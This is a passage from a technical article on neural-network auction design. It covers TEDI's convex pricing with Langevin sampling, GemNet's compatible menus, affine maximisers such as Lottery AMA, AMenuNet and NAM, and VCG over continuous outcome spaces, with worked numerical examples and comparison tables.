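has the right average. In the one-good example it equals ½[y + z − 10(y − z)²]. Draws of 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.7, draws of 0.9 and 0.4 give −0.6, and the extreme pair of 1 and 0 gives −4.5. A single pair says almost nothing about the true value of −0.03, which is another reason to average over thousands of profiles.

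Machine-learning software computes slopes by differentiating a number, so Ma and colleagues construct a loss function whose slope is the expression above:

½[u₀(y) + u₀(z) + c · (βu(y) − βu(z))], with c = u₀(y) − u₀(z).

The software must treat both c and the samples as constants. If it differentiated c too, the example's slope would average +0.10 instead of −0.03, and training would raise the price when it should lower it.

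Multiplying by u₀(y) alone, instead of the difference u₀(y) − u₀(z), would give the same average with more noise. For example, if the designer had a fixed income of 100 whatever the bidders did, that income would multiply every random fluctuation in the other factor, but it cancels in the difference. *Marrying Pricing and Advertising with LLMs* (2026) uses the same idea to train a language model that writes advertisements while a separate rule sets prices. It subtracts a leave-one-out baseline, the average payoff of the other samples, from each advertisement's payoff and proves that this doesn't change the slope estimate on average. With only two samples, such an estimator reduces to the covariance part of TEDI's formula. Ma's *Learning Revenue-Maximizing Auctions with Neural Affine Maximizer* also derives unbiased estimators, for a boosting function over a continuous outcome space.

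All these estimators require knowledge of how the probability of a choice depends on the parameters, which a seller in an ordinary market may not have. *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise* (2025) tests methods that use only the sales resulting from their prices. Its experiments, partly based on records from a Japanese supermarket service vendor, price 30 products for 120 simulated buyers. Each buyer takes at most one item, with probabilities that are not available to the methods. TEDI has thousands of parameters instead of 30 prices, so estimating slopes from outcomes alone would be much harder. It can avoid this because the designer knows each sampled type and how a softened bidder chooses.

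### Moving old samples instead of drawing new ones

The samples y and z have to follow the softened choice at current prices, and the prices change with every update. Drawing fresh samples each time would be expensive. TEDI instead starts each sample at a random point of the outcome space and then keeps moving it, using steps of a process known as Langevin dynamics:

y ← y + η · (slope of the bidder's utility at y) + √(2η/β) · noise.

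Here η is the step size and the noise is a new standard normal number for each good. The slope pulls the sample towards better outcomes, and the noise keeps it from settling on the best one. With enough small steps, the distribution of y approaches the density proportional to e^(βu).

For the bidder with value 0.6 and a price of 0.5, with η = 0.03 and β = 512, each step pulls x up by 0.003 and adds noise of about 0.011. Without the noise, a sample would take around 170 steps to move from 0.5 to 1. With one bidder, TEDI takes only two steps per update. This is enough because each update changes prices only slightly, so samples that followed the old density already nearly follow the new one. RegretNet saves work in a similar way by storing each misreport for the next pass. However, a poor stored misreport makes RegretNet underestimate regret, while a poor sample in TEDI makes training less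 accurate but leaves the mechanism truthful.

With three bidders, Ma and colleagues take 16 steps per update, but only for the 4,096 profiles in the current batch. The networks that turn the other bidders' reports into weights take the most computation, and their output can be reused for all 16 steps. Each profile is revisited only about every 16 updates, so its samples lag behind the prices. Because of this lag and the finite step size, the estimated slope is only approximately unbiased. As β rises and the density narrows, they reduce η from 0.03 to 0.01 and also reduce the step size for the network's parameters.

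Convex prices also make sampling easier, apart from their role in truthfulness. Any convex price makes utility concave, so the logarithm of the density is concave too, with no separate peaks, and Langevin steps converge quickly. The earlier price √x/2 is not convex, although it sells the good to exact bidders on the same terms as x/2. For a bidder with value 0.6, utility under √x/2 is zero at x = 0, falls to −0.104 near x = 0.17 and then climbs to 0.1 at x = 1. At β = 512, the density at the bottom of the dip is about e⁻⁵³ times the density at zero. A sample that starts near zero practically never crosses the dip, so a willing buyer appears in training to buy nothing. Under x/2, utility rises steadily and the sample drifts towards x = 1.

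The bidders' problem is also easier in a truthful mechanism, because each bidder faces fixed prices. *First-Order Bilevel Optimization for Non-truthful Auction Design* (2026) trains auctions in which bidders shade their bids, so each bidder's best strategy depends on the others' strategies. Its method estimates the gradient of the designer's objective by solving the bidders' game and a slightly perturbed copy. For auctions with several goods, it allots 40,000 gradient descent steps to the original game and 2,000 to the perturbed one. It also starts from an allocation rule that imitates a first-price auction, so that the first game is easy to solve. TEDI needs no such starting point, because each bidder's problem is separate and concave throughout training.

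### Running the trained mechanism

After training, the designer stops using the softened choice. When bidders report their types, the network turns the other bidders' reports into each bidder's prices, and a solver finds the outcome that maximises t · x − price(x) over the outcome space. This maximisation is concave, and Ma and colleagues run 5,000 steps of gradient ascent for each type profile, shrinking the step size from 0.2 to 0.0003. A finite menu needs only one pass through its list, so TEDI's guarantee requires more computation at the moment of sale.

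A solver stops close to the best outcome, not exactly at it. How much can a bidder gain from that? Fix the others' reports, and let u*(t) be the highest utility that type t can get at its prices. Suppose the solver always returns an outcome x̂(t) whose utility is within ε of the best,

t · x̂(t) − price(x̂(t)) ≥ u*(t) − ε,

and the mechanism charges price(x̂(t)), the menu price of the outcome it actually returns. If the bidder reports t′ instead, it gets x̂(t′) and pays price(x̂(t′)). This is one of the options on its menu, so its utility is at most u*(t). The gain from misreporting is therefore at most ε, however inaccurate the solver is for the false report. Since u*(t) is never negative, a truthful bidder loses at most ε by taking part. The designer can remove even that loss by giving the bidder nothing, for a price of zero, whenever the solver's answer has negative utility.

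The mechanism must charge the price of the outcome the solver returns, even if that outcome is slightly suboptimal. Suppose the price of x is x²/2, and the solver returns 0.5986 for a bidder with value 0.6, whose best choice is 0.6. If the bidder pays the price of 0.5986, their utility is about 0.000001 below the best. If the mechanism charged the price of 0.6 for the same outcome, the loss would be about 0.00084, more than 800 times as large.

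TEDI is therefore exactly truthful in theory and truthful to within the solver's tolerance in practice. Ma and colleagues report errors in bidders' utility below 10⁻⁶, compared with regrets of 0.0003 to 0.29 for RegretNet in the same experiments. RegretNet's figure is a lower bound on true regret, whereas TEDI's designer can calculate an upper bound on ε for each sale, because a concave function never rises above its tangent. If g is the slope of the bidder's utility at the solver's answer x̂, no outcome can beat x̂ by more than Σⱼ max{gⱼ(1 − x̂ⱼ), −gⱼx̂ⱼ}, summed over goods. For a bidder with value 0.7, a price of x/2 and an answer of 0.99, this is 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002. The bound still holds at a kink in the price, though it can be loose there. Ma and colleagues do not report such bounds.

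Small errors in utility can cause larger errors in payments. Under the price x²/2, a bidder who loses 0.000001 in utility may buy 0.0014 too much or too little and change its payment by nearly as much. This fits the measurements by Ma and colleagues, in which the solver's errors changed the designer's expected utility by less than 0.001.

### What training costs

The next table gives Ma and colleagues' measurements of the computing resources used in training for three bidders. All methods ran on a single Nvidia RTX 4090. Lottery AMA is an affine maximiser that learns a finite list of outcomes for all bidders together.

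| Method | Seconds, 10 goods | Seconds, 30 goods | Trillion operations, 10 goods | Trillion operations, 30 goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEDI | 1,731 | 2,965 | 390 | 5,600 |
| GemNet | 1,025 | 6,505 | 467 | 8,495 |
| Lottery AMA | 708 | 2,837 | 106 | 2,013 |
| RegretNet | 8,793 | 9,023 | 552 | 9,043 |

TEDI took 69% longer than GemNet at ten goods and less than half as long at 30. The operation counts are similar partly because Ma and colleagues chose the other methods' menu lengths and network widths so that the computation per update would grow with the number of goods at the same rate as TEDI's. GemNet, for example, had 64(m + 3) options per bidder. The table shows how much computation each method needs at roughly matched sizes, but not how much it would need to reach a given profit. A finite menu long enough to match TEDI's profit might need far more.

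At ten goods, TEDI-Discrete, which has a list of 416 outcomes and the same pricing network, needed 739 seconds and 103 trillion operations. Replacing the list more than doubled the time and nearly quadrupled the operations. The Langevin steps took 1,061 of TEDI's 1,731 seconds, or 61%, but accounted for only 20% of its operations. One likely reason is that each step depends on the one before it, so the graphics card cannot run them in parallel.

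Ma and colleagues list the carried-over samples as one of the method's main drawbacks. Each sample belongs to one type profile, so the designer has to fix the set of profiles in advance and spend computation moving the samples for all of them. Finite menus avoid this restriction because their choice probabilities can be computed directly for any type. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) trains one pricing network per bidder over a finite menu and draws 3,000 new values for each bidder at each of 10,000 updates, or 30 million per bidder. Its softened choice has a temperature of 0.03, equivalent to a β of about 33. In most runs the networks converged quickly and then kept oscillating, so fresh data was not enough to make training settle. The final results depended little on settings such as the temperature.

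A network trained on a fixed set of profiles can overfit them. Ma and colleagues guard against this by testing the network on separate profiles every 500 updates and keeping the version that earns the most. Sample size matters even for a mechanism with no network. For one bidder and 20 uniform goods, they calculated the prices of the mechanism conjectured to be optimal from 65,536 types, the same number used to train the network, and it earned 7.513. With prices calculated from 33.5 million types, it earned 7.563. TEDI earned 7.52, which lies between the two. They attribute this disappointing result to the limited β and the strength of the single bundle, but a shortage of data could also explain a gap of this size.

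A larger training sample reduces overfitting, but with one bidder it increases the computation needed for every round of Langevin steps. With several bidders, the computation per round depends on the batch, but a larger training sample means that each profile's Langevin samples are updated less often. Generating samples for any type without relying on earlier ones would let training draw new types continually. Ma and colleagues leave this as an open problem and suggest that a generative model trained to imitate the softened choice might solve it.

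They also suggest building the symmetry of the problem into the network. The ten uniform goods in the experiment are interchangeable, yet TEDI learned to charge 1.22 for the first good alone and 1.17 for the last. It charged 4.05 for the first seven goods and 4.16 for the last seven. A network that gave the same price to every bundle of the same size would have fewer ways to fit noise in the sample. Transformers can respect this kind of symmetry, but Ma and colleagues know of no network that is both symmetric and convex in the bidder's outcome and can still approximate every price function with those two properties.

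## Limited supply and several bidders

TEDI finds each bidder's outcome separately, from that bidder's own prices, so two bidders can choose the same good even when there is only one copy. Suppose two bidders have independent values uniform on [0, 1] for a single good, and each faces a price of 0.5. In a quarter of auctions, both buy and the designer is one copy short. With three bidders, at least two buy half the time. If the designer sells ten goods to three bidders in this way, the chance that no good has more than one buyer is (1/2)¹⁰, about one in a thousand.

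When bidders' choices together exceed the supply, scaling the allocations down until they fit breaks truthfulness, as Wang, Jiang and Parkes (2024) explain in *GemNet*. Suppose there is one unit of each of two goods, and two bidders may each buy one good for 0.5. Bidder A has values (0.8, 0.7) and bidder B has (0.9, 0.1). Both choose good 1, so the designer gives each a half chance of it and halves their payments. A's utility is then 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. If A reports (0.6, 0.7) instead, it gets good 2 for 0.5 and its utility is 0.2. Truthfulness fails because the mechanism picks A's best option at the original terms and then changes those terms, after which A would prefer the other good.

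Letting the bidders choose again at the scaled terms doesn't solve the problem. If B's values were (0.8, 0.75), both bidders would prefer all of good 2 to half of good 1, so demand for good 2 would exceed its supply instead.

A designer willing to give up some revenue can easily respect supply by letting the bidders choose in a fixed order, each from whatever the earlier ones have left. Later menus then depend on earlier bidders' reports, which the menu principle allows. For one good and two bidders whose values are uniform on [0, 1], the best scheme of this kind offers the good to the first bidder at 0.625 and, if the first declines, to the second at 0.5. Its expected revenue is 0.391. The second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2 earns 0.417, because each bidder's price depends on the other's report. It is harder to let every menu depend on all the other bidders' reports while keeping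 the combined choices within supply.

### Combinations the designer can deliver

Ma and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the designer can deliver any combination of individual outcomes, a condition they call outcome separability. This is partly an assumption about commitment, because the designer promises to supply whatever combination the bidders choose, even one the designer intensely dislikes.

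The condition always holds with one bidder, whose probability of getting a good never exceeds 1. It also holds for software, recordings and other goods that the designer can copy. In TEDI's experiments with several bidders, copies can cost money, and the expected cost of good j is

c₁ · maxᵢ xᵢⱼ + c₂ · Σᵢ xᵢⱼ,

where c₁ is a one-time production cost and c₂ is the cost of each copy. The maximum appears because the designer can coordinate the lotteries. If A has a 0.5 chance of the good and B a 0.3 chance, the designer draws one random number between 0 and 1, serves A if it is below 0.5, and serves B if it is below 0.3. Production then takes place only half the time. Under unit supply the two ranges must not overlap, so B would have to win on a different range, say from 0.5 to 0.8. This is possible exactly when the probabilities sum to at most 1.

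When a good can be copied, the bidders' choices still need to be compatible, but if they aren't, the designer can still deliver the goods and only loses money. For example, suppose a good costs 1 to produce, copies are free, and three bidders have values drawn uniformly from [0, 1]. The most profitable auction produces the good when the positive virtual values add up to at least 1. If the bidders' values are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their virtual values are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, each pays 0.5, and the designer makes a profit of 0.5. If the second and third values are only 0.2, the first bidder's price rises to 1 and nobody buys. If a learned rule mistakenly charged the first bidder 0.8 in the second case, the designer would sell one copy at a loss of 0.2.

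Procurement also satisfies the condition, because a buyer can always buy too much. Ma and colleagues tested TEDI with a designer who buys goods from three sellers, whose costs are uniform on [0, 1]. The designer values the first unit of each good at 1 and any further unit at 0, so if two sellers supply the same good, the designer pays both and wastes one purchase. The designer's average payoff from TEDI, net of the cost of any double purchases, was 5.51 for ten goods and 11.15 for 20. Running the best procurement auction for each good separately gave 5.31 and 10.63.

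Another version of the experiment used divisible goods, where extra units keep some value. The first full unit of a good is worth 0.63 to the designer and the second adds 0.23, so it often makes sense to buy from several sellers. TEDI again did better than separate auctions, with 2.80 against 2.56 for ten goods.

### Paying for over-commitment

A seller with one copy of each good can imitate this arrangement by pretending that it could obtain more copies at a high price. Its utility in training becomes

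Σᵢ pᵢ − κ Σⱼ max(0, Σᵢ xᵢⱼ − 1),

where κ is the penalty for each unit sold beyond the first. Ma and colleagues describe penalties of this general kind and cite a textbook chapter by Jason Hartline and Anna Karlin, which shows how to turn a problem with infeasible combinations into one without them by charging the designer for those combinations.

Whether the best auction under this objective oversells depends on the penalty κ. With one good and two bidders whose values are uniform on [0, 1], it sells a second copy whenever the lower bidder's virtual value exceeds κ. At κ = 0.5, it oversells when both values are above 0.75, which happens in one auction out of 16. At κ = 1 or more, it never oversells, because no virtual value exceeds 1. This calculation relies on Myerson's formula, so it doesn't show what penalty would prevent overselling with several goods.

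Even with a large penalty, a learned rule will make small errors, and these matter most near ties. In the second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2, if the learned prices are 0.01 too low wherever the rival's report sets them, both bidders buy whenever their values are above 1/2 and within about 0.01 of each other. The designer therefore oversells in about 1% of auctions. With ten such goods, at least one is oversold in nearly 10% of auctions. If the prices are 0.01 too high instead, neither bidder buys in those cases. The designer never oversells but loses about 0.005, or 1.2% of its revenue.

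A heavy penalty pushes the network towards prices that are slightly too high, but training minimises an average over sampled types, so it guarantees nothing about any particular type profile. The theorem that TEDI can approach the best truthful mechanism does not provide this guarantee either, because it assumes the designer's utility is continuous, which rules out an infinite penalty.

A designer with only one copy has to break a promise whenever two bidders choose it, and any rationing rule brings back the incentive to misreport. A penalty is therefore a good model of a seller who can buy a replacement copy or compensate a disappointed bidder, as an airline does when it overbooks, but only an approximation for a seller of a painting or a radio licence. Ma and colleagues state in the published version of their paper that TEDI cannot be applied directly to learn feasible auctions with unit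 supply.

### GemNet's compatible menus

GemNet, the method of Wang and colleagues, keeps a separate menu for each bidder. Its design guarantees truthfulness, its training penalises overselling, and a further step after training removes any that remains. RegretNet's design instead guarantees that the designer never oversells, and its training penalises profitable misreports.

For each bidder, GemNet uses a network that takes the other bidders' reports as input and outputs a list of options, each with its probabilities and price. Wang and colleagues used lists of 300 or 1,000 options. The bidder's own report is never an input, so the menu principle applies throughout training. With one bidder there are no other reports, and GemNet is the same as RochetNet.

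Wang and colleagues call the menus compatible if the bidders' favourite options together never allocate more than one unit of a good, whatever the types. During training, they penalise the amount by which the chosen options exceed supply. TEDI would use a similar penalty, and both have the weakness that some conflicts remain.

The step after training changes prices to remove these conflicts. In the earlier example, A has values (0.8, 0.7), B has (0.9, 0.1), and both want good 1 at 0.5. If the designer raises A's price for good 1 to 0.65, A switches to good 2 and the conflict disappears. But A's menu depends only on B's report, so the new price applies to every type A might have when B reports (0.9, 0.1). If A's values were (0.95, 0.2), A would still buy good 1, and B would still want it too. The designer must then raise A's price further, or change the menu that B faces when A reports (0.95,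 0.2). Changing B's menu affects other types of B and may create new conflicts.

Because the conflicts are linked in this way, Wang and colleagues solve for the price changes together. They put types on a grid and write a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with continuous variables for the price changes and 0-or-1 variables for which option each bidder would take after the changes. The constraints keep the options taken within supply at every grid point. Menus that are already compatible stay as they are. Each bidder's new prices still depend only on the other bidders' reports, so the mechanism remains exactly truthful.

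Without simplification, this program would need an average of 548,866 yes-or-no variables even for two bidders and two goods. Wang and colleagues cut this to 28, which solvers handle easily, by adapting the grid to the learned menus and leaving out options that cannot affect the result. For example, if an option is far worse than the best one at some grid point, no reasonable price change would make the bidder choose it there, so the program does not need a variable for it.

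### Between the grid points

Real types fall between the points of a grid, and compatible choices at the grid points do not ensure compatible choices elsewhere. GemNet handles types between grid points using Lipschitz bounds, which limit how fast a function can change.

Suppose every type lies within 0.01 of a grid point in each of two goods. Moving from the grid point to the true type changes the difference in a bidder's value between two options by at most 0.02, because the options' probabilities differ by at most 1 for each good. The other bidders' reports also move by up to 0.01 per good, which changes the options and prices on the menu by an amount limited by a bound on how steeply the network responds to its input. If a bidder's favourite option at the grid point beats the others by more than both effects combined, it remains the favourite throughout the surrounding cell. The program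 therefore requires this margin, so that choices compatible at the grid point stay compatible throughout the cell.

The margin reduces revenue, much as raising prices by 0.01 did in the second-price example. The designer can shrink the margin with a finer grid, but halving the spacing multiplies the number of grid points by 2ⁿᵐ for n bidders and m goods, which is 16 for two bidders and two goods and 512 for three bidders and three goods. A network that responds less steeply to other bidders' reports also needs a smaller margin, but it may lose some of the revenue that comes from tailoring prices to those reports.

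GemNet's largest published tests have either eight bidders or ten goods, but not both. The eight bidders compete for two goods, and each value can take only two levels. This makes 2¹⁶ = 65,536 type profiles, so a grid can include every one. With ten levels per value, the same auction would have 10¹⁶. The ten-good test has two bidders with unit demand, so each wants only one good. A menu without lotteries then needs at most ten options besides "nothing", instead of 1,023. Neither test shows that GemNet can handle many bidders and many goods with additive, continuous values.

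The table sets out which guarantees each method gives under unit supply.

| Method | Truthful | Never oversells | Finite list of outcomes | Grid of types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | approximately | yes | no | no |
| TEDI with a penalty | yes | approximately | no | no |
| GemNet | yes | yes | yes | yes |

GemNet gives both guarantees exactly, but it uses both kinds of discretisation. Its grid is less harmful than the classical linear program's, which requires rounding reports to the nearest grid point. GemNet's bidders can report any type, and the grid is used only to check and adjust the menus.

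The two approaches cannot currently be combined by learning convex prices with TEDI and then adjusting them as GemNet does, because GemNet's program uses yes-or-no variables for individual options and a pricing rule offers infinitely many. Raising all of TEDI's prices by a margin works for one good but not for several, for the same reason that Guo and colleagues' repair of RegretNet does not extend beyond one good.

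### How hard exact compatibility is

When each value can take only two levels, theory now gives exact, compatible menus. The optimal auction of Liu and colleagues needs no lotteries. Its main idea is to rank bidders by how many goods they alone value highly.

Suppose two bidders value each of two goods at 1 or 2, with equal chance. Selling each good in a separate optimal auction earns 3 on average, because each good sells for 2 unless both bidders value it at 1. In the auction of Liu and colleagues, a bidder can still buy each good for 2, but can also buy the pair for 3 if the rival values both goods at 1. With that offer, a bidder who values only one good at 2 pays 3 instead of 2, and one who values both at 2 pays 3 instead of 4. The first type of bidder is twice as common, so expected revenue rises to 3.125.

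The discount never causes a conflict. A bidder gets it only when its rival values both goods at 1, and such a rival buys nothing itself, because it faces prices of at least 2 for one good and 3 for the pair. When both bidders value the same good at 2, only one of them gets it. The other loses nothing, since at a price of 2 the good would have left it no surplus. (Bidders who are exactly indifferent choose what suits the designer.)

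Liu and colleagues also show why this success is unlikely to extend to all distributions. Even with two goods, computing the optimal revenue is #P-hard when both the number of bidders and the number of possible values can grow. Under Bayesian truthfulness, the same problem has a fast algorithm, which can work with each bidder's average chance of winning. The hardness result applies to computing the optimum exactly or with errors that become very small. It does not rule out quickly finding truthful auctions that never oversell and come reasonably close to the optimum.

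### Attempts to go further

*BundleFlow* (2025) learns menus for a single bidder who may value a bundle at more or less than the sum of its goods' values. It suggests training one such menu for each of several bidders, with prices that depend on the other bidders' reports and with GemNet's penalty for overselling. The hardest part of GemNet to extend is the price adjustment, which needs a grid over bidders' values. With ten goods, a bidder can have a different value for each of 1,023 bundles, so even two levels per value would give 2¹⁰²³ types for each bidder. *BundleFlow* leaves an adjustment that needs less computation to future work.

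In June 2026, Jiang and colleagues, a group that includes all three of GemNet's authors, computed upper limits on the revenue of any truthful auction. They treat GemNet as the best known method that is exactly truthful. With two bidders and two goods, their limit is within 1.8% of GemNet's revenue. Their calculation also starts from a grid of types, but it uses a neural network instead of a table with separate entries for every type profile, so the number of parameters need not grow with the grid.

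Gaps between grid points are a problem here too. For uniform values, Jiang and colleagues can extend a limit computed on a coarse grid to a fine one, and then to the continuous distribution. For other distributions, they prove only that the limit becomes valid as the grid gets ever finer. Their largest auction with continuous values has three bidders and two goods.

A designer can avoid the grid by choosing one feasible outcome for all bidders together instead of giving each bidder a separate menu. Ma does this in NAM with up to ten bidders or 30 goods.

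## Affine maximisers over a continuous set of outcomes

TEDI and GemNet give each bidder its own prices, so the bidders' choices may together exceed the supply. An affine maximiser scores every feasible division of the goods among the bidders and chooses the one with the highest score, so it cannot oversell.

### Scores, payments and truthfulness

Write x = (x₁, …, xₙ) for an outcome in which bidder i receives the goods with probabilities xᵢ. The score of x is

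S(x) = w₁(t₁ · x₁) + … + wₙ(tₙ · xₙ) + λ(x),

where the weights wᵢ are positive numbers and λ is the boosting function. The designer fixes the weights and λ before anyone reports. Let W be the highest score of any feasible outcome, and let W₋ᵢ be the highest score when the designer leaves out bidder i's value. If x is the winning outcome, bidder i pays

pᵢ = [W₋ᵢ − (W − wᵢ(tᵢ · xᵢ))] / wᵢ.

The bracketed term is how much bidder i's presence lowers the rest of the score, including the boost. With equal weights and no boosts, the mechanism is VCG.

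The proof of truthfulness follows the one for VCG. A truthful bidder's utility, its value minus its payment, is (W − W₋ᵢ)/wᵢ. If the bidder misreports and the designer picks x′ instead, the bidder's utility is (S(x′) − W₋ᵢ)/wᵢ, where S(x′) uses the bidder's true type. The report does not affect W₋ᵢ, and S(x′) cannot exceed W, so no misreport gives the bidder a higher utility than reporting truthfully. A truthful bidder's utility is never negative, because adding its value never lowers any outcome's score.

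This proof works for any set of candidate outcomes, discrete or continuous. The designer searches only among outcomes that respect unit supply, so there are no conflicts to repair afterwards.

### A reserve price as a boosting function

Take two bidders, one good, equal weights of 1 and the boosting function λ(x) = (1 − x₁ − x₂)/2, which gives a bonus of 1/2 for keeping the good. The score is

S(x) = 1/2 + (t₁ − 1/2)x₁ + (t₂ − 1/2)x₂.

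The score is highest when the good goes to the higher bidder if that bidder's value is above 1/2, and when the designer keeps the good otherwise. With values of 0.8 and 0.6, bidder 1 wins. The best score without bidder 1 would be 0.6, and the winning score excluding bidder 1's value is 0, so bidder 1 pays the difference, 0.6. If the second value were 0.3, the best score without bidder 1 would be the 1/2 from keeping the good, and bidder 1 would pay 0.5. This is the second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2.

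With m goods, the designer adds up one such term per good. The boosting function for separate second-price auctions with reserves therefore needs only m terms, whereas a list would have to contain every deterministic outcome.

With a curved boosting function, an affine maximiser sells lotteries. Suppose λ(x) = −(x₁² + x₂²)/2 and the two bidders' values are 0.8 and 0.6. The affine maximiser chooses the feasible outcome with the highest score, which gives the bidders probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and charges them 0.20 and 0.10. If each bidder instead faced its own price of x²/2, as TEDI could arrange, they would ask for probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, which are infeasible because they add up to 1.4.

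### Lists of candidate outcomes

Anton Likhodedov and Tuomas Sandholm began tuning weights and boosts by computer in 2004. They and their successors gave every deterministic outcome its own boost. Each of the m goods can go to any of n bidders or to nobody, so there are (n + 1)ᵐ outcomes, which is 9 for two bidders and two goods but 1,048,576 for three bidders and ten goods.

*Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* introduced Lottery AMA, which fixes the length of the list and learns the outcomes and their boosts. As in RegretNet, a softmax for each good keeps the probabilities within supply. The list starts with 2,048 or 4,096 random outcomes, and training uses the softened choice with β = 100. With one bidder, the method reduces to RochetNet.

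Lotteries can raise revenue substantially. On a distribution built to reward them, with two bidders who each want only one of four goods, Lottery AMA earned 2.06 on average over eight runs, compared with 0.84 for the same method restricted to deterministic outcomes. For two bidders and two goods with uniform values, however, every outcome that won after training was deterministic. Revenue was 0.868, compared with 0.833 for selling the goods separately and 0.871 for a family of affine maximisers that Pingzhong Tang and Sandholm optimised in 2012. The learned boosts favoured giving both goods to the same bidder over splitting them, and favoured leaving goods with the seller even more.

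In the uniform case, only 7 to 10 of the 4,096 outcomes on the list ever won. When the researchers retrained only these outcomes from their original starting values, revenue averaged 0.870, compared with 0.772 for an equally short list with new random starting values. A long list thus seems to help mainly by providing many random starting points, a few of which turn out well.

Lottery AMA becomes less effective as the auction grows. For three bidders and ten goods, it earned 5.345, less than 1% above the 5.31 from selling the goods separately. For five bidders and ten goods, where there are about 60 million deterministic outcomes, several attempts all failed to beat separate sales.

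*A Scalable Neural Network for DSIC Affine Maximizer Auction Design* (Duan, Sun and colleagues, 2023) keeps the list but changes how training finds it. Its method, AMenuNet, uses a transformer, a network that models how its inputs relate to one another, to compute all the outcomes, weights and boosts from public descriptions of the bidders and goods. The network doesn't take the reports as input, so the proof of truthfulness still applies. The table compares revenue for uniform values, with the length of each learned list in brackets.

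| Bidders and goods | Deterministic outcomes | VCG | Separate sales with reserves | Lottery AMA | AMenuNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | 243 | 1.66 | 2.08 | 2.24 (256) | 2.28 (128) |
| 3 and 10 | 1,048,576 | 5.00 | 5.31 | 5.35 (4,096) | 5.59 (512) |
| 5 and 5 | 7,776 | 3.33 | 3.36 | 2.85 (2,048) | 3.39 (1,024) |

With five bidders and five goods, Lottery AMA earned less than VCG. Its list of outcomes was too short to contain VCG, which needs 5⁵ = 3,125 outcomes even if it always sells every good. AMenuNet did better with half as many outcomes as Lottery AMA, so the length of the list was not the only problem. With three bidders and ten goods, AMenuNet earned slightly more than RegretNet's 5.54, which came with some regret.

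AMenuNet still depends on the length of its list. In three settings where Duan and colleagues varied the length, longer lists generally earned more revenue but took more computation. They could not run a list of all deterministic outcomes for two bidders and ten goods, where there are 59,049 such outcomes. In one of the uniform settings, the outcome that sells nothing had a large boost on the learned list and often won, so the network had in effect learned a reserve price.

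In theory, a long enough list of outcomes always suffices. *Mode Connectivity in Auction Design* shows that rounding the probabilities in an affine maximiser's list reduces revenue by at most ε and leaves at most about (16m³/ε²)ⁿᵐ different outcomes. For two bidders, two goods and ε = 0.01, that is about 10²⁴. The bound is very loose for so small an auction, but its exponent grows with both the number of bidders and the number of goods.

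### NAM: a boosting function for every outcome

Ma's Neural Affine Maximizer (NAM) replaces the list of outcomes with a neural network that represents λ over the whole outcome space. The rest of the mechanism stays the same, so NAM is truthful for any setting of the network, and it respects unit supply.

With one bidder, this amounts to TEDI's approach. If the bidder's weight is 1, the bidder pays λ's maximum value minus λ(x), which is a pricing rule. With several bidders, the inputs differ from TEDI's because a boosting function takes every bidder's outcome and no reports. For three bidders and ten goods, that is 30 probabilities.

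The designer loses nothing by restricting λ to concave functions, for much the same reason that TEDI can use only convex prices. A lottery whose boost is below the average boost of the outcomes it mixes never wins, so raising its boost to that average changes no payments and can change the winner only when there is a tie. With a concave λ, the score is also concave, which makes the search for the best outcome reliable.

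How can training adjust λ? If the weights are all 1, the payments add up to

revenue = W₋₁ + … + W₋ₙ − (n − 1)W − λ(x*),

where x* is the winning outcome. In the reserve example with values 0.8 and 0.6, this is 0.6 + 0.8 − 0.8 − 0 = 0.6. The maxima are easy to differentiate, because a small change in λ changes each maximum by the change in λ at the outcome that attains it. The last term is harder, since x* itself can jump.

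As in TEDI, a softened choice smooths the jump. The designer draws x at random with a density proportional to e^(βS(x)) and replaces λ(x*) with its average. The covariance identity then gives the slope of that average as

E[∇λ(x)] + β · Cov(λ(x), ∇λ(x)),

which the designer can estimate from samples of x. Ma's unbiased estimators let ordinary gradient methods train the boosting function.

For two bidders and two goods, NAM found an auction with lotteries that earns 2.4% more than the best known deterministic truthful auctions. Affine maximisers have no regret, so regret cannot explain this gain, as it might for RegretNet. Ma argues that training with finite menus tends to produce deterministic auctions that are not optimal. Lottery AMA's result for two uniform goods is consistent with this, since the learned auction was deterministic even though the method allows lotteries. In larger settings,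 with up to ten bidders or 30 goods, NAM also earned more than existing methods with comparable computation.

### VCG over a continuous space

The same idea works for a designer who wants to maximise welfare. *A Neural Network Auction For Group Decision Making Over a Continuous Space* (Bachrach, Gemp and colleagues, 2021) proposes a VCG mechanism for groups that must agree on one point in a continuous space, such as the site of a school or the mix of assets in a fund. All bidders share the outcome, so there is no supply constraint.

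Suppose a group has to pick a point z between 0 and 1. Bidder A values it at 1 − z² and bidder B at 1 − (1 − z)². Total value is highest at z = 0.5, where each bidder's value is 0.75. Without A, the group would choose z = 1, which B values at 1, so A pays B's loss of 0.25 and has a utility of 0.5. If A exaggerates and reports 1 − 3z², the choice moves to z = 0.25. A's value rises to about 0.94, but its payment rises to 0.56, and its utility falls to 0.375.

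A finite VCG auction can ask each bidder for a table of values, but a continuous one cannot. Bachrach and colleagues therefore use neural networks to describe preferences, whereas NAM uses a network to describe the rules. Their system works in three stages:

1. It asks each bidder for its value at randomly chosen points and trains a network to fit the answers.
2. It sends the networks' parameters to the designer, who adds the networks together and climbs by gradient ascent to the point with the highest total.
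3. The designer repeats the climb once for each bidder, leaving that bidder's network out, to work out the payments.

The guarantee depends on how well the networks fit the bidders' values. If a bidder's network is within δ of its true values everywhere, the bidder can still end up as much as 2δ worse off, after payments, than with its best possible report. The climb can also stop at a local peak, because the networks need not be concave. Bachrach and colleagues suggest starting from many random points or restricting the form of the value functions. They describe a demonstration system but report no experiments.

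### When the search is not exact

A VCG mechanism can stop being truthful if the designer misses the best outcome. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) gives an example with one good and three bidders. Alice values the good at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. A faulty algorithm gives the good to the second-highest bidder, and the VCG formula charges the third-highest bid. If everyone is truthful, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would do better to bid less than Bob, so that she wins and pays $1 million. Bob would then want to bid even lower, and no bidder has a strategy that is best whatever the others do.

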